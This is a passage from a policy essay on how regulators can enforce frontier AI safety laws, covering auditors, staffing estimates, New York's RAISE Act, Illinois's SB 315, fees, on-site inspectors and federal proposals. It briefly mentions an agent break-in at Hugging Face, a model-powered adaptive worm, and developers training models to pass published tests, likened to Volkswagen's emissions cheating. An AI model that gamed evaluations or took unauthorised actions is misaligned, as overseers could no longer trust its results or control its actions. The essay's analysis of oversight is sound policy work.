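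Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. It has begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Publication makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result, as some employers in New York City did with their bias audits. But Anthropic chose all of its evaluators itself. One of them, the consultancy Accenture, helps its own clients adopt Anthropic's models under a partnership announced in 2025, which would probably count as significant other business under the forum's letter.

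Copying the Gujarat system for frontier models would be difficult. A regulator can assign auditors at random only if there are enough of them, and few organisations can evaluate these models well. Rechecking an auditor's results is also harder. A second technician can put another probe in the same chimney, but two competent teams may get different results from the same model because they gave it different tools or instructions. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors could already do simpler checks, such as whether a company ran the tests it described and whether its report matches the logs, and another team could repeat them.

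### The work that remains for a public agency

Auditors are most useful for the first steps of enforcement, looking for violations and noticing them. In the earlier example of 2,000 New York employers, the chance of paying a penalty was about 0.03%. Suppose independent auditors examined every employer and noticed 80% of violations. The chance would rise to 40% if the city still pursued half of those violations, but it would be zero if the city pursued none.

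Whistleblowers help agencies notice violations. They also help prove them, because they can provide the internal messages that show what a company knew. But agencies can't plan when whistleblowers will come forward. An agency that relies on them learns about the companies with unhappy or courageous employees and may hear nothing about the others.

Private lawsuits help with the later step in enforcement where Texas failed for 13 years, the decision to act. They are the best protection against an attorney general or president who doesn't want a law enforced, if victims know what happened to them and can take the company to court. But plaintiffs usually can't sue until they have been injured, which is too late for a law meant to prevent catastrophes.

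A public agency therefore still has to act on dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. It is also the natural body to choose and recheck auditors, investigate tips, and demand documents from companies that no employee has reported. This work needs fewer people than inspecting every company, but they must have legal powers and technical skill. In California, an employee's tip and an auditor's unfavourable report about a breach of SB 53 would both end up with the attorney general, because nobody else can seek the law's penalties.

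## Writing obligations a small agency can enforce

Legislators can reduce the staff an agency needs by writing duties that are easy to check. Each way of doing this has a drawback, usually that the law covers less or that companies can more easily comply without becoming safer.

### Few companies, and a list of them

A small agency can examine each company more closely when a rule covers fewer of them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced computing power with revenue as the test for which developers count as "large", which left fewer companies with the heaviest duties. Revenue is also easier to check, because it appears in a company's accounts, while often only the developer knows how much computing a training run used.

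Any such line excludes some risks. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of frontier models burdens relatively harmless ones. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, worry about overlooking harmful ones. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Someone who released such a worm might have no dealings with a large developer, so a regulator that receives reports only from large developers might learn of it from the news.

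New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. But its penalty clause applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller developer that fails to publish or report breaks the law without risking a fine under it.

The agency learns which developers it supervises through registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which names its main owners and three contact people. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. Spangler reported that registration would begin in November 2026, two months before the other duties.

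After a hearing, the office can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day without waiting for the attorney general to sue. That is $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company in the group, so the amount alone is a weak threat. The office must also publish a list of registered developers, which may matter more because a journalist or competitor can question why a well-known AI company is missing from it.

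Legislators can also make a company show that a law doesn't apply to it. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider whose model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission then presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and it is up to the provider to argue otherwise.

New York City could use the same approach for its hiring law by requiring employers above a certain size to declare each year which software scores their applicants and how recruiters use the scores. An employer that filed nothing would be breaking the law whether or not it used a covered tool, which would remove much of the uncertainty that the Cornell researchers could not resolve. The burden would fall mainly on employers with nothing to declare. If 10,000 employers each spent two hours on the form, the total would be 20,000 hours, about a year's work for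 12 people.

### Violations that officials can see from their desks

The easiest violation to prove is a missing document. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 30 days. An official can spot a missing audit just by checking the deadline. But the auditors check whether a company followed its own framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so a company with a weak framework can pass.

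Some deadlines are easier to police than others. New York requires developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. To prove that a report was late, the state must find out what the company's staff knew and when. The act's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are easier to check because their due dates are known in advance. A developer can ask for a different schedule, but the office must agree.

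New York could make incident reports just as easy to check by requiring a quarterly statement from every developer, including those with no incidents to report. A missing statement would then be a violation, and a false one would be easier to penalise than a failure to report an incident. The requirement would still depend on a good definition of an incident. New York copied California's definition almost word for word, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside it too, and the 72-hour reporting deadline would not have applied.

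A company can also frustrate an investigation by having no records. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), state laws require developers to report incidents but not to keep particular evidence. New York's act does require a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for test logs and records of what AI agents did would help an investigator far more. But the logs of thousands of agents are expensive to store and may contain customers' private data, so legislators would need to limit the rule to certain tests or a shorter period.

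If a company has the records but won't hand them over, the agency needs a penalty for refusing. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same maximum fine for this as for breaking the Act's main duties, which removes the incentive to withhold documents to avoid a larger fine. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the Act applies that to misleading national authorities and certification bodies.) Under a 1% maximum, a provider with €20 billion in turnover could be fined at most €200 million for refusing, so it would save money by withholding documents that it expected to lead to a €600 million fine.

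Fines for misleading answers can work even when the main case is weak. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading officials during its purchase of WhatsApp about whether it could match users' accounts on the two services. The Commission didn't have to show that the purchase had harmed competition. But officials might send very broad requests and then punish honest mistakes, so companies need a right to challenge a request and enough time to answer.

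Penalties scaled to revenue give companies of different sizes a similar incentive to comply. New York's maximum penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation is 0.6% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.015% for one with $20 billion. Scaling penalties does not add to the staff time an agency needs to find violations, but a larger fine gives the company more reason to fight the case.

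### One duty in three forms

Suppose legislators want developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. They could write this duty in at least three ways:

- **A general standard.** "A developer shall take reasonable care to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release."
- **A self-written plan.** "A developer shall publish a plan for testing its models, follow it, and keep the results."
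- **A fixed test with a filed report.** "A developer shall run the tests on the agency's current list and file the results and logs at least 14 days before release."

The table estimates how much work each version would create for an agency that checked every release. It assumes ten developers, each with three major releases a year, and officials who each work 1,600 hours a year. For the general standard, it again assumes that a full review takes six people three months, or 2,400 hours. The other figures are guesses about how long careful staff would need.

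| Form | What officials do | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Evaluate each model to judge whether the developer's tests were adequate (30 × 2,400) | 72,000 | 45 |
| Self-written plan | Read each plan (10 × 80); compare it with the records of each release (30 × 150); resolve unclear wording for one release in five (6 × 200) | 6,500 | 4.1 |
| Fixed test with a filed report | Check each report against its logs (30 × 34); repeat the tests for one release in five (6 × 200); keep the list of tests current (3,200) | 5,420 | 3.4 |

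No agency would check every release under the general standard. An agency with four staff could evaluate two or three of the 30 models and would have about a 9% chance of examining any particular release.

The other two forms need similar numbers of staff because most of the work under a fixed test goes into maintaining the list, which takes two people however many companies the law covers. On these assumptions, self-written plans need fewer officials than fixed tests when there are fewer than about eight developers, and more officials above that number. With 40 developers, the plans would need about 16 officials and the fixed tests fewer than eight.

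Fixed tests have a clearer advantage when the agency has to prove a violation. If checking that a report exists and is complete takes four hours, one person could check all 30 releases in three weeks. Under a self-written plan, the agency may have to argue about what the plan means, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Under a general standard, both sides would hire experts to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done.

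A company can pass a fixed test without being safe. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected the official emissions test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions in ordinary driving. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on a published list of tests, so the agency would have to keep some tests secret and change them often. Even an honest developer's results won't reveal a new kind of danger that the listed tests don't cover.

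The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the California, New York and Illinois laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing tests into a statute, which may take years to amend, but a weaker one against a list of tests that an agency can revise every few months. New York's office can add reporting requirements, though the act doesn't clearly let it order particular tests.

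Most American legislators have chosen plans that companies write themselves. CSIS found the same approach in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Opponents of such plans want the government to decide what is safe enough. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Such standards would fix the problem of companies setting their own limits only if the government employed people who could set better ones.

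The three forms also work well together. A filed report on a short list of tests would give the agency something to check for every release, a self-written plan would address risks particular to one company, and a general duty of reasonable care would cover conduct nobody foresaw. The agency would rarely use the general duty, so it could take on the long case needed to prove a breach. But developers would have to satisfy three requirements at once and could not be sure in advance what the general duty required.

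Companies can still meet a paperwork requirement without making anything safer. An employer in New York City can comply with the hiring law by publishing an audit with terrible results. A report is more useful if the law attaches a consequence to its contents. For example, the law could make a developer wait 30 days before releasing a model that exceeded a threshold, so that officials could ask questions.

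Any of these forms would cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If testing and filing cost $500,000 a year, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $5 million would spend 10%. This is the main reason to exempt small developers or give them shorter forms. Legislators can also have the agency run the tests for companies below the threshold at public expense, but this brings back some of the staff costs the threshold was meant to avoid.

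### Making companies pay for their supervision

New York charges large developers the full cost of administering its act, in proportionate shares. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also charges companies for its work, billed roughly $300 per hour of staff time in 2023. At that rate, policing the fixed tests in the table would cost about $1.6 million a year, or $163,000 for each of the ten developers. Even the 45 people needed for the general standard would cost each developer only about $2.2 million a year, less than 0.5% of the smallest developer's revenue. With fee funding, finding 45 people who could do the work would be harder than covering their cost.

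American drug regulation shows what fees can achieve. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to apply for approval of a new medicine. In the 2025 fiscal year, an application with clinical data cost about $4.3 million. Industry fees now pay for close to half of the agency's budget of around $7 billion, and for about two-thirds of its work on human medicines. In the first five years, fees paid for roughly 600 more reviewers. The General Accounting Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

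In return for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines, which now give it about ten months for a standard review. Statutory deadlines can keep cases from dragging on as Ireland's data protection inquiries did, but they can also lead to rushed decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to be later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a severe warning. After FDA staff disputed the data, the researchers corrected some of it and reached the same conclusion. A rule that lets a regulator extend a deadline once, if it publishes its reasons, could reduce this risk.

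Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the industry. Congress must renew the drug fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with companies before each renewal. New York's arrangement gives developers less leverage because the office recovers its costs whether or not it approves of their conduct. Developers could still lobby the state to keep those costs low. A statute can make this harder by setting a minimum budget or letting the agency, rather than the legislature, set the fee each year.

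Hiring can also lead to capture, because regulators and companies recruit from the same small group of experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. Another member has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. A waiting period before officials can work for a company they supervised would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would make the public job less attractive.

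### Inspectors who work at the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on resident inspectors as well as documents. In 2024 it posted at least two at each of the country's 54 operating nuclear power plant sites. They work there every day, can enter almost any part of the plant, and report to the commission. The commission moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff. The agency had about 2,800 employees that year and a budget of $944 million, more than four-fifths of which it recovered through fees.

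Placing two inspectors at each of eight large AI developers would take 16 people. If each cost $300,000 a year including overheads, the agency would spend $4.8 million a year, or $600,000 per developer. Inspectors could attend the meetings where executives decide on a release, read test results before anyone summarises them, and hear about problems from staff who would never file a formal complaint. This access would raise the chance of noticing a violation much more than another set of document requests would.

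Having inspectors on site wouldn't guarantee that an agency acts. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, although inspectors had been at the plant for years. The commission had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February. Its own inspector general concluded that the commission did so in large part to limit the owner's financial losses.

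AI developers would also be harder to inspect this way than power plants. Their experiments run in data centres far from the office, and thousands of agents can act in the time an inspector takes to read one log. An inspector who depended on OpenAI's own monitoring might have learned of the Hugging Face attack no sooner than the company did.

### Statistics about the agency's own work

From 2028, New York's office must publish an annual report with combined, anonymous information about critical incidents. The act doesn't require it to report how many documents it checked, requests it sent or violations it confirmed, or how long its cases took. Without these figures, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a year without penalties reflects good behaviour or an inactive office. Such figures can be useful. In Ireland, for example, a table of fines imposed and collected showed that appeals held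 up almost all of the money.

New York could easily add a public record of which developers filed each quarterly summary on time. The state exempts those summaries from its public records law, so only the office can tell when a developer misses a deadline. Publishing only the filing dates would reveal no trade secrets.

Publishing statistics can also weaken enforcement. If an agency reports that it examined two of 30 releases, companies learn how small their risk is. Officials may also favour quick cases that improve their totals, as Chinese internet regulators do when they count deleted posts. Publishing the figures a year late would limit the first problem. To address the second, the agency could report the size of each case as well as the number of cases.

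States could also save staff time by sharing what companies send them. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act allows its office to send reports to other government bodies. If three states shared one technical reviewer for each framework, they would avoid reading the same document three times, though a mistake by that reviewer would affect all three.

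### Proposals for a federal regulator

Several proposals in 2026 would have given this work to a national body. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. An industry body could pay market salaries and hire quickly. But FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Ramzanali and Lenhart therefore argue that an AI version would be weak without a statute and a public agency behind it. They want Congress to create a new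 expert agency that would also handle competition and data protection in technology markets.

Negotiators on a Senate draft wanted to give the federal government a stronger power, to block unsafe models, as well as impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In the same month, Senator Mark Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before release, according to Belmore's *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell later set out six principles for federal law in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

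If an agency can block releases, a company loses sales while it waits for permission, so it has good reason to send complete documents quickly. This is how the FDA gets large amounts of evidence without searching for it. If the agency has to sue for a fine instead, a slow case benefits the company. An understaffed agency with the power to block releases would probably build up a backlog or approve models after a superficial look. Overriding state laws while granting this power would also be risky, because New York's fee-funded office could lose its work before a federal replacement had hired anyone.

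In August, a separate proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) relied more on filings. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, using figures that auditors could check, and would disclose any material change within four business days. The group chose this subject because automated research could make AI advance faster than officials can revise fixed standards. The four-day deadline resembles the one American companies already face for announcing major events to investors, so their lawyers would know how to meet it. Private reviewers could help examine companies, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Officials would still need to recognise which reported changes were dangerous.

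### Passing the law before funding the agency

Some advocates would, with good reason, pass an ambitious law first and find the staff later. A disaster or scandal may create enough political support to pass a law, but only for a few months, and a legislature has little reason to fund inspectors for a law that doesn't exist. Companies may also start to prepare as soon as a law passes, as Anthropic did when it wrote a new framework for SB 53.

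New York City's hiring law gave the agency that enforces it no new resources, and the experience there is evidence against this approach. Starting without funding can do lasting damage if companies learn to ignore the law, because staff hired later then have to change companies' expectations as well as their conduct.

Building enforcement capacity also takes longer than writing a statute. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect the institutions for governing very powerful AI to take years to develop, and conclude that governments should start before such AI exists. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states are taking on difficult AI laws without the expertise that federal agencies or large companies have. The order of the steps also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that an OpenAI policy blueprint, which looked like a list of obligations,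 was a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For example, requiring outsiders to evaluate a model achieves little until enough qualified evaluators exist.

Illinois wrote such a sequence into its statute. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and the requirements for a safety framework and an audit begin a year later. New York instead lets its office charge developers for the staff it still needs.

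Passing a law early therefore makes sense if the law raises its own funding and begins with duties that one or two officials can check, such as registration and filing. Duties that need expert judgement can start later, on a date written into the statute. If a legislature can't agree on any funding, a short law that existing staff can enforce is likely to change more than a long one that they can't enforce. However, the most dangerous conduct may stay unregulated for longer under this approach, because it is usually the hardest to check.

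### What AI tools could do for regulators

A small agency could use AI to compare two versions of a safety framework, check a report for missing sections, search test logs for unusual behaviour and trace the owners of a company that buys chips. Zhu's study of seven developers' frameworks used AI for much of its comparison.

AI tools would also change how the three forms of the testing duty compare. If they cut the time for reading plans, reports and logs by 80%, self-written plans would take about 2,260 hours a year instead of 6,500. The hours for fixed tests would fall only from 5,420 to about 4,600, because repeating tests and maintaining the list involve less reading. An agency with good tools might prefer self-written plans even for ten developers, although it would still face arguments about the plans' wording.

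Companies can use the same tools. A developer could easily generate 10,000 pages in response to a request, or word documents so that the agency's model overlooks a weakness. The best models also come from the companies that the agency supervises. An agency that used OpenAI's model to review OpenAI's reports would have to worry about bias and about confidential information reaching the company. It could use models from two competing developers, run one on its own computers, and have staff recheck a random sample of the results.

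AI can't obtain documents that a company refuses to hand over, since that takes a legal power and an official willing to use it. It also can't take responsibility for a penalty, so someone at the agency has to understand the evidence, including the parts a model found, well enough to defend it before a judge.
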